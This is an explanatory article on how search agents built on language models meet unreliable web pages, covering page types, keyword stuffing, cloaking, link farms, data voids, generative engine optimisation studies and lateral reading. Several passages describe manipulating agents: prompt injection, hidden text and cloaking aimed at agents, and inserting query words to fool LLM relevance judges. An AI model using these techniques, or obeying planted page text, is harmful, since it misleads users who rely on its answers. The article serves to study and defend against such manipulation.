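# Unreliable web pages and the deception of automated search agents

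## What is a search agent, and what kinds of pages does it find?

A search agent is a program that sends queries to a search engine for a user, reads what comes back, and answers the user's question or acts on it. Chatbots with web search are a familiar example. The term also covers the AI summaries above Google's results, research tools that run for several minutes and produce a report, and shopping assistants, some of which can place orders. Current search agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text. This ability lets it write queries, read pages and compose answers.

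An LLM's training data stops at a certain date, which is one reason developers connect it to a search engine. Its answers then depend on pages that the developer has never seen. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such a search agent with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the LLM draws on a collection of documents that the developer keeps. The developer can delete a bad document from that collection. A search agent takes in whatever an outside company's search engine ranks near the top, and its developer can't delete pages from the web or control the ranking. The paper cites a programmer who used code from ChatGPT that came from an unreliable page on GitHub, a site where people share code. Using it exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

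Prompt injection is text in a page that gives the agent instructions, such as to recommend one shop and ignore all others. Dong and colleagues count it as a separate risk from false information, which is the concern here. False information contains no instructions and does harm when the agent repeats it as true, so an agent that ignored every instruction it found on the web could still report a joke as a candidate's policy.

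### From request to answer

Suppose a user asks for a waterproof walking jacket that costs under £100 and can arrive by Friday. The agent first has to decide whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current or may have changed, such as prices or facts about people and products. It answers questions about established facts without searching. The jacket request calls for a search because prices and delivery times change.

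Next the agent writes queries. It might try "waterproof walking jacket under £100", and later the name of a promising shop and the word "delivery". Systems differ widely at this step. Microsoft offers developers a quick mode in which the model, without planning, passes the user's question straight to the search tool and relies on the top-ranked sources. By contrast, according to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews (its summaries above the search results) and AI Mode (its version of search for longer and more complex questions) may both use "query fan-out", which means running several related searches for a single question.

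The search engine returns a list of results, each typically with an address and a snippet (a title and a short extract). Anthropic's tool supplies the address, the title, the page's content and the date the site was last updated. No field records who runs the site or whether its makers are serious, so the agent has to infer both. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, the company built AI Overviews to present information "backed up by top web results", so a page that ranks high is also more likely to shape the summary.

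After searching, the agent reads what it has found. OpenAI's *Web search* says that the company's reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before they answer) can search, open a page, and find something within a page. In many systems the model receives plain text, without the layout from which a human visitor could see at a glance what sort of site it is. Often it does not receive all of the text either. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text that a model can work on at one time. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of research on agents, describes WebThinker, a research agent that uses a second LLM to summarise pages according to what the agent was looking for when it clicked. Filtering and summarising keep irrelevant text out and save money, but they can also remove small print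 ("this site is satire", "prices valid until March") before it reaches the model that writes the answer.

After reading, the agent either stops or searches again with better queries. Anthropic says a single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more. For the jacket, the agent might look at half a dozen shops, discard one that has sold out, and check delivery times at the rest. Longer research jobs work in much the same way on a larger scale. *Deep Research* (2025), another survey, divides them into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. The jacket search ends with a recommendation and links, or with an order if the user has given the agent the means to pay.

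A voter might ask where a city council candidate stands on rent control. The agent searches for the candidate's name plus "rent control" and might get the campaign site, a local newspaper's report of a debate, an opponent's leaflet and a satirical blog, all of which match the query. It opens two of them, picks out the sentences near the words "rent control", and writes a paragraph with a citation. This looks like a question about a single fact, so by Anthropic's figures it may get only one to three searches, fewer than the jacket question. The voter can check the cited source, but other pages may also have shaped the answer, since OpenAI notes that its models often consult more sources than they cite.

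### What the first agents assumed about their sources

People were delegating searches to software before Google existed. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) presented the Internet Softbot (from "software robot"), a University of Washington program that took a goal from its user and worked out which online services to query, and in what order. For instance, to find a researcher's e-mail address, it could use a directory service called netfind, which required the person's institution. The Softbot would first search bibliographic databases for one of the researcher's technical reports, get the institution from that, and then query netfind.

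This planning relied on a model of each service, which the programmers wrote by hand. The model listed the input the service needs and what is true after it runs. According to the netfind model, the program has the person's user name and machine after netfind runs. The published model has no entry for a wrong or dishonest reply. Etzioni and Weld did consider safety, but they were concerned about harm the Softbot itself might cause, such as deleting irreplaceable files when a user told it to free up disk space.

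A year later Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, surveyed the young field and were more explicit about sources. They compared the search engines of the day to taxi drivers, who take passengers to an address and leave them there, and the Softbot to a hotel concierge, who saves them the trip. They also forecast programs that would filter search results by publisher, because "it is easy to tell what organization is behind a particular Web document". A user could then ask for product catalogues from AT&T or US West, two telephone companies, and get nothing else. They also wrote that once the Softbot had consulted SABRE, an airline reservation system, it must be able to conclude that it had the price of every flight between two cities. If it learned of a fare increase or a new flight, it would withdraw that conclusion and look again. The design therefore allowed for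 outdated information, but not for deliberately false information.

This assumption was fair for airline databases and university directories, whose operators had little to gain from false entries, but it failed for web pages within a few years. Piper's *Web Hoaxes, Counterfeit Sites, and Other Spurious Information on the Internet* recounts a dispute over whaling by the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State. A protest group copied the tribe's home page to an address ending in .org (the tribe's own ended in .com), and the pages it linked to called the Makah murderers. Many visitors assumed that the .org address was the tribe's real one. The ownership record for that address named a "Makah Nation" in Vancouver, Canada. Only a further check showed that the tribe has its headquarters in Neah Bay, Washington, and that the Canadian address was a front.

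### Nine kinds of page

Piper sorted spurious sites into seven groups: counterfeit, malicious, product, fictitious, parody, hacked and disinformation. Piper deliberately left out honest mistakes, and the list has no group for pages that exist mainly to rank highly in search results. Once these are included, along with the ordinary honest pages they compete with, most of what a search agent finds falls under nine headings.

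| Kind of page | Who makes it | Why | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official page | The person, company or body it is about | To inform, sell or win support | Seldom by outright falsehood; often selective |
| Independent page | Reporters, reviewers, academics, hobbyists | To inform, or to build a readership | None, though errors occur |
| Partisan page | Allies, opponents, advocacy groups | To persuade | Varies; many declare their side |
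| Parody page | Comedians, writers, protesters | To mock | Usually none |
| Clone site | Mostly fraudsters | To take money or personal data | Yes |
| Advertisement presented as advice | Sellers, or publishers who earn commission | To sell | Yes, about the motive; the facts may be right |
| Keyword-stuffed page | Anyone who wants more visitors | To rank higher | Aimed at the ranking software first |
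| Content farm | Publishers of cheap articles in bulk | To earn money from advertising | Often none; truth is beside the point |
| Outdated page | Anyone, official bodies included | To inform, at the time | None |

The headings overlap, as Piper says his own do, and the last column is the hardest to fill in. An official page is good evidence of what its owner says, but weaker evidence of everything else. Piper classes legitimate commercial sites as misleading because they slant their information toward a sale. Their claims may all be true, but readers should treat them as advertising. The maker of the jacket is the best source for its list price but a poor source on whether it leaks. Similarly, a candidate's own site shows the position the candidate wants voters to see, and may leave out an awkward vote from two years ago.

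Official pages can also mislead because they are out of date, even if everything on them was true when written. Examples are a shop's old price list and a page from a candidate's earlier campaign, written before the candidate changed position on rent control. The date on a search result helps only partly, because it shows when someone last updated the site, and a site updated yesterday can still contain a paragraph from five years ago.

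Partisan pages become a problem when their makers hide which side they are on. Piper's example is a site under the name of Martin Luther King, Jr. that Stormfront, a white nationalist organisation, ran for students to find. It had a polished design, cited "government documents" and offered links to historical writings and suggested books. Two links on the home page gave clues to its origin, one to a Stormfront e-mail address and one to the firm that designed the site, but Piper notes that most visitors do not normally click on such links. An agent that keeps only the main text of a page could easily lose both. The site's purpose was partisan, but its method was close to that of a clone site, which copies a company's name and look to pass as that company. The maker of a clone site needs visitors to stay fooled until their payment has gone through.

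A parody depends on readers noticing the joke, but some parodies are hard to recognise. Two creative writers produced the Ed Report, a bogus government report about civilians on a covert operation, in dull official language that made it convincing. Piper found it hard to recognise as a hoax until he clicked through to its latest press release, which mentions an award for new media writing. Because this clue was on a separate page, a person or program that opened only the report would have missed it.

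Protesters against the World Trade Organization (WTO) copied its home page around the time of the Seattle protests of November 1999 and filled the copy with inside jokes. The Center for International Legal Studies in Salzburg mistook the copy for the real page and wrote to invite the WTO's director general, Mike Moore, to speak at a conference. The site's makers accepted and sent their own speaker, who told the audience, among other things, that Americans would do better to auction their votes to the highest bidder. The centre realised it had been hoaxed only after an e-mail announced the speaker's death. The makers were plainly deceiving people on purpose by then, but the centre had sent the original invitation simply because the page looked right and nobody there checked further.

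The remaining pages in the table are commercial, and they may manipulate the ranking software or mislead the reader. Google's definition of spam includes both, covering techniques "used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly", according to a revised wording reported by the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable. A keyword-stuffed page repeats search words to manipulate its ranking, but it may sell a real jacket at the price it shows, leaving the buyer little to complain of. A list of the ten best jackets whose publisher earns commission on each sale may rank on its merits and get every fact right, yet still mislead the reader about why a certain jacket comes first.

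Content farms are harder to classify. They publish thousands of articles on whatever people search for, and an accurate article earns them no more than an inaccurate one. Google (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which also covers manipulative AI-generated text. In a sample by Dong and colleagues, an LLM flagged 4.3% of top-ranked results as probable content farms. Many of the articles on these sites are probably true, but nobody checked them, so an agent that reads one has only the text and its search ranking to rely on.

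## How do misleading pages get to the top of search results?

A search engine ranks millions of pages by features that software can measure, mainly the words on a page and the links that lead to it. These features don't show whether a page is true. A page's owner chooses the words and can often buy or fake the links, and owners have used both methods to raise misleading pages in the rankings since the 1990s. Because LLMs now do more of the reading, some site owners write for them as well.

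### Counting words

The simplest way to rank pages is to count how often the search words occur on each one. Suppose someone searches for "jacket". A shop's description of a waterproof jacket uses the word 4 times, while another page repeats it 60 times and contains little else. A raw count ranks the second page higher.

When a search engine ranks pages by how often they contain the search terms, site owners can easily raise a page's rank by repeating those terms, which is called keyword stuffing. *Spam*, a section of a textbook that Cambridge University Press published in 2008, gives the example of the search "maui golf real estate". Someone who types that probably wants to buy a property, so sellers had a strong incentive to build pages that repeated those four words.

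Later formulas give less and less credit for each repetition. The best known is BM25, which many search systems still use to make a first rough selection of pages. If tf (term frequency) is the number of times a word occurs on a page, the word's score is

tf × (k + 1) / (tf + k)

where k controls how quickly the score levels off, and 1.2 is a common value. The full formula also marks down long pages and gives rare words more weight, but a single search word and no length correction are enough to show the effect. The shop's 4 uses score 4 × 2.2 / 5.2, or about 1.69. The other page's 60 uses score 60 × 2.2 / 61.2, or about 2.16. The stuffed page still wins, but by less than 1.3 to 1, and no amount of repetition can take it past 2.2.

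Under BM25, using a search word 60 times instead of 4 adds about 0.47 to a page's score, while using a second search word once adds 1. A spammer therefore gains more by mentioning many different search terms than by repeating one of them.

Search engines usually give words in titles and headings more weight than words in the body, because a short title normally names the page's main subject, while a long page mentions many things in passing. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test search engine that ranks pages separately on the title, the headings, the description, the machine-readable markup and each passage of body text, then adds up scores based on those ranks. In this engine, a ten-word title can therefore raise a page's score as much as an entire passage can.

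Bill Cheswick, a computer security researcher, built a set of pages to find out which of these features mattered most. *Bill Cheswick's Web Marketing Experiments* lists about a dozen designs, all aimed at the search "used cars". One had only a long title. Others had a single heading in one of several sizes, many repeated keywords, or the same keywords plus a line of real content. Another was just a lot of relevant text, and the last was "all-out". Cheswick gives no rankings, but the list is a fair catalogue of what people were trying when AltaVista was a leading search engine. He says site owners used these tricks all the time and usually hid them.

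### Hidden text and cloaking

Spammers hid repeated keywords because a page that says "jacket" 60 times puts customers off. Cheswick mentions three methods: tiny fonts, text in the same colour as the background, and text so far down the page that visitors would have to scroll to it. The search engine's software read the page's code and indexed the hidden words with the rest. The code also has fields that visitors never see, such as a list of keywords, which were meant to help search engines. Spammers filled these fields with popular search terms that had nothing to do with the page, or copied their contents from a page that already ranked high.

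After search engines began screening out heavy repetition, spammers moved on to showing people and software different things. A doorway page contains text chosen to rank for certain searches, but it redirects visitors' browsers to another page, usually a commercial one. With cloaking, the server sends one page to human visitors and another to a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index. The server may identify the crawler by the program name included in each request or by the network address the request comes from.

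In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006), Wu and Davison published what they described as the first automatic method for finding harmful cloaking. In their example, visitors see a page that sells iPods, while the crawler's copy also lists brands of digital cameras and laptops and perhaps "cheap plane ticket". Simply comparing the two copies isn't enough to identify harmful cloaking, because honest sites also send crawlers different pages. Some leave out advertisements, for instance, which helps the search engine. Many pages also change between visits.

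Wu and Davison's method therefore has two steps. It first downloads a page twice, once posing as a browser and once as Google's crawler, and keeps the page as a candidate only if the crawler's copy has more than a set number of extra words. It then downloads another pair of copies for each candidate, so that a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples) can tell ordinary changes over time from a consistent difference between what people and crawlers receive. Wu and Davison trained the classifier on pages they had labelled by hand, using 162 features of the text and links. On test pages, 93% of those it flagged were harmful cloaking, and it caught 85% of the harmful cases. When a version used only two copies, 77% of the pages it flagged were harmful.

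Wu and Davison then ran the method on about 4.4 million pages from the Open Directory Project, a web directory that researchers often used as a sample. The first step left 364,993 candidates, and the classifier flagged 46,806 of them. After correcting for errors, they estimated that about 51,800 pages were cloaked, or more than 1% of the directory. The correction depends on a hand check of 400 candidates, of which 52 were cloaked, so the estimate is approximate. It is also probably too low, because all the downloads came from a university's network, and a site that recognised crawlers by their network address would have sent the ordinary page every time.

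Major search engines forbid this kind of cloaking, but it was still in use years later. *A Comprehensive Approach to Undermining Search Result Poisoning* (Wang, 2014) shows a single web address that served a counterfeit Louis Vuitton shop to visitors arriving from search results and a page full of keywords to the search engine's crawler. In another scheme, spammers broke into other people's websites. When a hacked site received a request, it contacted a central server, which returned either an address to redirect the visitor to or text for the crawler to index.

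### Counting links

Ranking by links was meant to get round all this. A page's owner can write anything on it, but a link from another site is a rough sign that somebody found the page worth visiting. According to *Spam*, Google was the first search engine known to use links on a large scale. In PageRank, its original formula, every page starts with the same small score and passes most of its total score on to the pages it links to, divided equally among them. A link from a page that many good pages link to is therefore worth more than one from an obscure page, and repeating "jacket" 60 times doesn't raise a page's score.

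Spammers can exploit this formula because anyone can make more pages. In the usual version, a page passes on 85% of its score. Suppose a spammer sets up 1,000 pages with no incoming links, each of which links only to the page the spammer wants to promote. Each passes on 0.85 of the starting score, so the target ends up with 1 + 850 = 851 times the score it would have had alone. Such a group of pages is called a link farm. Spammers also buy links, post them in blog comments, and add them to hacked sites, which may already have a good score to pass on. Wang describes networks that combined the old tricks with the newer one by using link farms to push doorway pages up the rankings.

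Ranking pages by their links made spamming search results harder. To rank well, a new page now needs either real recognition or a supply of fake links, and search engines look for patterns that suggest the links are fake. But a link shows only that someone pointed to a page. A popular parody can collect thousands of genuine links from people who enjoyed the joke, and a ranking formula counts them just like links to a reliable source.

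### When there is hardly anything to find

All these techniques help a page outrank others, but some queries, called data voids, have few reliable pages to outrank. Almost any page that matches such a query ranks high. Data voids occur for breaking news before reporters have written anything, for obscure people and companies, and for phrases that one group has invented and nobody else uses.

Cheswick created a misleading top result by accident. To keep the words "used cars" out of certain parts of his test pages, he wrote "previously owner horseless carriage" instead. His pages became the only ones in the search indexes for those words, so they would have come up first for anyone who searched for them, without needing keyword stuffing, cloaking or links.

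Real voids can be almost as empty. A search for a city council candidate's name plus "rent control" may match only three or four pages, and if the candidate has never published a position, a satirical blog could easily come first. Search agents may encounter voids more often than people do, because an agent that splits a question into narrower searches has fewer pages to choose from in each. A person might notice how thin the results are, and an agent may be able to as well, but a result list includes no warning that good sources are missing.

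### Writing for the language model

A high-ranking page may still have little effect on an agent's answer, because the agent chooses which results to use and how much of the answer to base on each. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) tries to influence those choices. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO*, which they presented in 2024 at KDD, a data mining conference. They said they wanted to help small publishers, but political campaigns and sellers who rank their own product first can use the same methods.

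The researchers assembled 10,000 queries and tested their methods on 1,000 of them. For each query, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the text of Google's top five results and had it write an answer with citations. Then they picked one of the five pages at random, had an LLM rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again. Some rewrites added statistics, quotations or citations. Others made the text more fluent or more persuasive, and one stuffed it with keywords from the query.

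*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* measures a page's visibility mainly by its share of the answer. This share counts the words in the sentences that cite the page, weighted by e^(−p/n) for sentence p of an answer with n sentences. Later sentences therefore count less, and in a ten-sentence answer a word in the first sentence counts about two and a half times as much as one in the last. The shares of the five pages add up to 100. Unedited pages averaged 19.3. Adding quotations raised the average to 27.2, a gain of 41%, which is the main source of the claim that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%". Keyword stuffing lowered the average to 17.7.

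Aggarwal and colleagues also tested a few of the methods on Perplexity, a commercial search agent. Adding quotations again gave pages the largest share of the answer, and keyword stuffing again reduced their share. But stuffed pages scored higher than unedited ones (28.1 against 24.7) when an LLM rated how prominent and relevant each citation seemed, so the study's evidence against keyword stuffing is somewhat weaker than summaries usually suggest.

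The individual examples are more troubling than the averages. In one, the rewritten page credits a figure on Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and its visibility rose by 132.4%. In another, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots, and visibility rose by 65.5%. Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that the experiment had no strong check that such additions were true. Invented statistics might raise a page's visibility as much as real ones.

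Martinez's more basic objection to the 40% figure is that the chosen page was already among the five the model had to read, so the experiment can't show that GEO helps a page get found. The gain also comes partly at other pages' expense, because the shares have to add up to 100. When all five pages added citations, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the page ranked first lost 30.3%.

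*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) also criticises the original study for giving no confidence intervals, and reports intervals 5 to 7 percentage points wide for how often one search agent cited particular sites. The original study's gain from adding citations was 5.3 points. The comparison isn't exact, since Aggarwal and colleagues averaged over 1,000 queries, which removes much of the noise. The criticism applies more strongly to site owners who check a few answers before and after an edit and claim it worked.

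### What later tests found

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, with more than 1,900 queries covering retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the page was edited, rather than the page's share of the answer. Only 3 of 54 combinations of editing method and subject gave a statistically significant gain. None of the three was in question answering, and no method worked on a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Moving an unedited page to the top of the text given to the model improved its citation position far more than editing did.

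| Change to the page | Share of the answer, Aggarwal and colleagues (19.3 if unedited) | Places gained, retail products, Puerto and colleagues | Places gained, web questions, Puerto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | −0.07 | −0.53 |
| Make the text more fluent | 24.7 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Add citations | 24.6 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Use a more persuasive tone | 21.3 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
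| Stuff with keywords | 17.7 | – | – |
| Move to first place in the model's input | – | 2.77 | 0.87 |

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different measures. A model may devote more words to a page full of quotations without citing it any earlier, so both results can be right. That seems plausible, although the two teams also used different models. For a false claim, a page's share of the answer arguably matters more than its citation order, since the third source cited can mislead a user just as the first can.

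The same team also let several pages adopt a method at once, and the average gain shrank steadily as more pages used it. This is expected when pages compete for the same few places, and it suggests that any effective method will work best before it becomes popular.

Kim and colleagues included the search itself, which neither of the other studies did. They collected 171,003 web pages and built a system that selects candidates with BM25, reorders them with a second model, and passes the best to an LLM that writes the answer. Then they edited a page, returned it to the collection, and reran the whole search. Rewriting only the body text often reduced a page's visibility. Martinez reports that edited pages appeared in the top 20 about 9% less often, in the top 10 after reordering 16% less often, and among the final citations 6% less often. One likely reason is that BM25 matches exact words,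 and a smoother rewrite may replace the words people search for. Edits to titles, headings and markup helped prevent this loss.

This is strong evidence that a rewrite can backfire, but the test was biased toward that result. Kim and colleagues tested only pages that had already reached the last stage, so at the earlier stages an edit could only keep a page in or eliminate it. The test can't show how far an edit would raise an obscure page, which is what matters most to someone making a misleading page.

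In newer methods, an LLM learns which rewrites work instead of following a fixed recipe. *AgenticGEO* (2026) reports an overall visibility score of 25.48 for its own system, 23.71 for the best earlier one and 20.69 for keyword stuffing. It is hard to judge how much of this progress is real. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, observe that benchmarks differ in what they let an editor change, so a method can look better simply because it had more freedom. In the 45 studies, Martinez found no technique that had a lasting effect across different products on whether search agents find a page in the first place.

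Commercial agents often use sources that differ from the ordinary search results. According to *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Google's results contain only some of the pages ChatGPT cites. An audit described by Martinez found that 53% of the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. Agents rewrite questions before they search, which probably explains part of the gap. A misleading page may therefore reach an answer even if it does not rank for the question the user typed.

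### Which old techniques still matter?

Repeating a word 60 times achieves little now, but using the searcher's exact words still helps. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, asked nine LLMs to rate how relevant short passages were to a query. Some of the passages were 100 words picked at random, with the query inserted. Given the simplest instructions, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these as perfectly relevant, a grade that the instructions reserved for passages containing the exact answer. The models overrated sensible passages on the wrong subject more often, though usually with a grade below perfectly relevant. Inserting the query worked better than inserting a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer.

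These were models from 2023 and 2024, and one of the newest, GPT-4o, was much harder to fool with random words. Alaofi and colleagues note that matching words also sway people who judge relevance. But the weakness may not be confined to old models or to one stage of a search. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that planted content can deceive the software that selects pages, the software that reorders them, and LLM judges. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) also examines planted words in other languages, and describes the strength of such attacks as poorly understood.

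Keyword stuffing did nothing or did harm in the GEO studies, but the results probably differ because the experiments tested different stages. The GEO studies measured what a model does with pages it already has, when extra keywords only make the text worse. Relevance ratings affect which pages reach the model. A spammer could do well by putting the likely query in the title and once in the text, and writing the rest of the page normally.

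Links still matter, at least where an agent relies on a search engine that counts them, because they help determine which pages the agent sees and in what order. Puerto and colleagues found that order mattered more than any change to the text.

Hidden text may have become more useful. An agent that receives a page as plain text can't tell that a paragraph is white on a white background, so the model reads it like any other unless an earlier step removes it. Cloaking works just as easily on agents. If an agent's requests identify it by name or network address, a server can send it a page that no person will see, and a user who follows the citation to check the answer will find a different and perhaps harmless page.

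## Why do people often cope better than software, and when do they fail?

People see a web page's layout, pictures and address along with its words. Many search agents get only the text or a snippet, so they have less to judge the page by, even if the model understands text as well as a person does. The table shows roughly which cues reach the model, though systems differ and some developers pass on more.

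| Cue | In extracted text | In a snippet | In an image of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, logo, pictures | Lost, apart from captions | Lost | Kept |
| Tone | Kept | A sentence or two of it | Kept, if the text is legible |
| Absurd details | Kept, unless a filter drops them | Often lost | Kept, if they fall within the image |
| Web address | Lost, unless the tool supplies it separately | Usually supplied | Lost, unless the image includes the address bar |
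| Disclaimer | Kept, unless a filter drops it or it is on another page | Usually lost | Kept, if it falls within the image |

People also use what they know about the world, and they can check other sources. Software can do both as well. A model picks up a great deal of general knowledge in training, and an agent can run another search.

### What a reader notices

Text extraction does the most damage to layout. An article in a joke newspaper may sit among silly headlines, doctored photographs and mock advertisements, so a visitor can guess what sort of site it is before reading the article. An agent that keeps only the article loses these cues. People who lose them also mistake satire for news. In the early days of the web, stories circulated about academic papers that cited The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, as a news source. In an earlier article, *Better Read That Again*, Piper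 blames both sloppy work and search engines that listed an Onion story without naming the site.

Some agents work from screenshots, using vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. This restores the layout, but the model still has to draw the right conclusion from it. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that such models find content more or less credible depending on which news outlet it seems to come from, and warns that someone could exploit this to make false content look respectable. A clone site does roughly this when it copies a company's logo. The study tested eight outlets with artificial images rather than real screenshots, so it doesn't show whether a model would notice that a page looks like a joke.

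Extracting a page's text preserves its tone, but readers can no longer rely on clumsy writing to spot a low-effort fake. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news texts, some written by people and some by six LLMs. The participants couldn't reliably tell the two apart, even when the model was small. Those who said they knew the subject well judged more accurately, which suggests that knowledge helps more than an ear for style.

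Absurdity should be the easiest cue for software to detect, because it is in the text and a model's training covers the facts needed to recognize it. Don Descy, who taught web evaluation at a university in Mankato, Minnesota, made a page that presented the city as a tropical paradise. Anyone who knows that Minnesota is cold can see through it, though some visitors apparently arrived in Mankato expecting palm trees. A current LLM could also detect the deception if it compared the page with what it learned in training.

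Professionals can also miss absurd claims. In January 2002 a spoof Associated Press story claimed that an anti-hunting group had put orange hunters' vests on more than 400 deer in Ohio. Piper reports that Fox News, ESPN.com and the Wall Street Journal's website repeated the claim, although catching wild deer and putting vests on them is nearly impossible. The journalists presumably knew something about deer, but they trusted the agency's name and didn't check with the agency.

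Disclaimers and addresses help only those who look at them. John Henderson, a librarian at Ithaca College, made a page of bogus facts about AIDS, some credited to Johns Hopkins University, and admitted at the bottom that he had invented them. A reader who stops halfway misses the admission, and an agent that filters the page may miss it too. Addresses are easy to misread. When a professor asked 20 students whether the fake World Trade Organization site was the official one, nearly half said it was, although its address was gatt.org and the real one was wto.org.

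### How well do people judge unfamiliar sites?

Visitors rely heavily on a website's appearance. In 2002 B. J. Fogg's group at Stanford University had about 2,700 people compare the credibility of live websites, and nearly half of their comments mentioned the design. A few years later Donald Leu's group at the University of Connecticut showed seventh-graders a well-made hoax site about the "Pacific Northwest tree octopus", an invented endangered species. Nearly all of the children judged the site reliable. Seeing the layout, pictures and full text made it more convincing, and they didn't know enough about octopuses to reject it.

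Adults with far more education can do almost as badly. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites and talk through their reasoning. Participants could leave a site at any time and look up anything.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two American organisations of children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a socially conservative group that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half the historians couldn't decide, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

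In another task, participants had to judge an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages in the United States would raise food prices and cost jobs. The Employment Policies Institute ran the site and described itself as a nonpartisan research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, was behind both, but neither site mentioned it. After five minutes, the researchers told participants who hadn't found the institute that somebody else was paying for the site, and gave them up to three more minutes to find out who.

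| Result | Fact-checkers (10) | Historians (10) | Students (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving its first page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Average score for minimumwage.com before any hint, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Number who traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Average time to trace it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

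The participants' comments show which cues misled them. Students liked the College's bullet points, its logo and the lack of advertisements. One student thought its .org address might mean it had government funding, although anyone can register one. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the article's references, and several trusted it more because it cited academic journals, but the references also included two Yahoo news blogs and an online dictionary. References survive text extraction, so an agent could easily make the historians' mistake.

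### Leaving the page

Wineburg and McGrew use the term "lateral reading" for the fact-checkers' method of leaving a page almost at once to see what other sources say about its owner. One fact-checker spent six seconds on the minimum wage article before she opened the site's "About" page and learned the institute's name. The institute's description of itself didn't help, so she searched for the name, skipped the first four results, and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a site about lobbying and front groups. The entry described the institute as one of several fronts created by a public relations firm. She then found a radio story that backed this up. The search took a little over two minutes, and she barely read the original article.

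One historian also tried to look the site up, but she searched only for its name, typed with a stray space, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding "conservative?" to the search didn't help, so she gave up and went back to the site to judge its research for herself. An agent's search can fail in a similar way, because a group that publishes a lot about a subject can fill the results with its own pages.

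An agent is well equipped for lateral reading in some respects, because it can open pages quickly and doesn't get bored. But the fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before reaching a conclusion about minimumwage.com, while a question about a single fact typically gets one to three searches, according to Anthropic's figures. The fact-checkers were also asking about the site itself. If a user asks whether higher wages raise food prices, an agent will probably search for wages and food prices, and it would have to decide for itself to look up the Employment Policies Institute.

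The gap between the groups is large, but the study doesn't show how people in general would do. The samples were small, the fact-checkers did this kind of work for a living, and the scoring rewarded participants for finding out who was behind a site, which is the purpose of lateral reading. The historians may also have done badly partly because the tasks were outside their field. In McGrew's later study, *Internet or Archive?*, both historians and fact-checkers found reliable information efficiently when they searched on a disputed historical question.

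People can learn to read laterally, and several classroom trials have improved students' judgements. But according to *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Swedish students may find this kind of checking difficult, especially those who think they are good at judging digital sources.

### When searching makes things worse

Lateral reading sends people to a search engine, which may return other misleading pages. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023) ran five experiments to test whether searching helps people recognise false news. Each day they picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, had six professional fact-checkers rate them, and asked members of the public to rate them too, with or without searching online.

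Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles. In the first experiment, with 3,006 Americans, encouragement to search raised the chance that someone rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. The increases in the other four experiments were between 6.6 and 10.7 points. Waiting three to six months, by which time fact-checks might have appeared, made little difference.

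In the second experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way. Three of the experiments used this before-and-after design, which is weaker because some people might change their answer just because they are asked twice. The other two compared randomly assigned groups and also found that searching increased belief. But neither found a statistically significant effect when people rated the articles on a seven-point scale, so the effect is probably real but modest.

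In the last experiment, a browser add-on recorded what Google returned. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief rose among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This doesn't prove that the results caused the belief, because people's own choice of search words partly determined what they saw.

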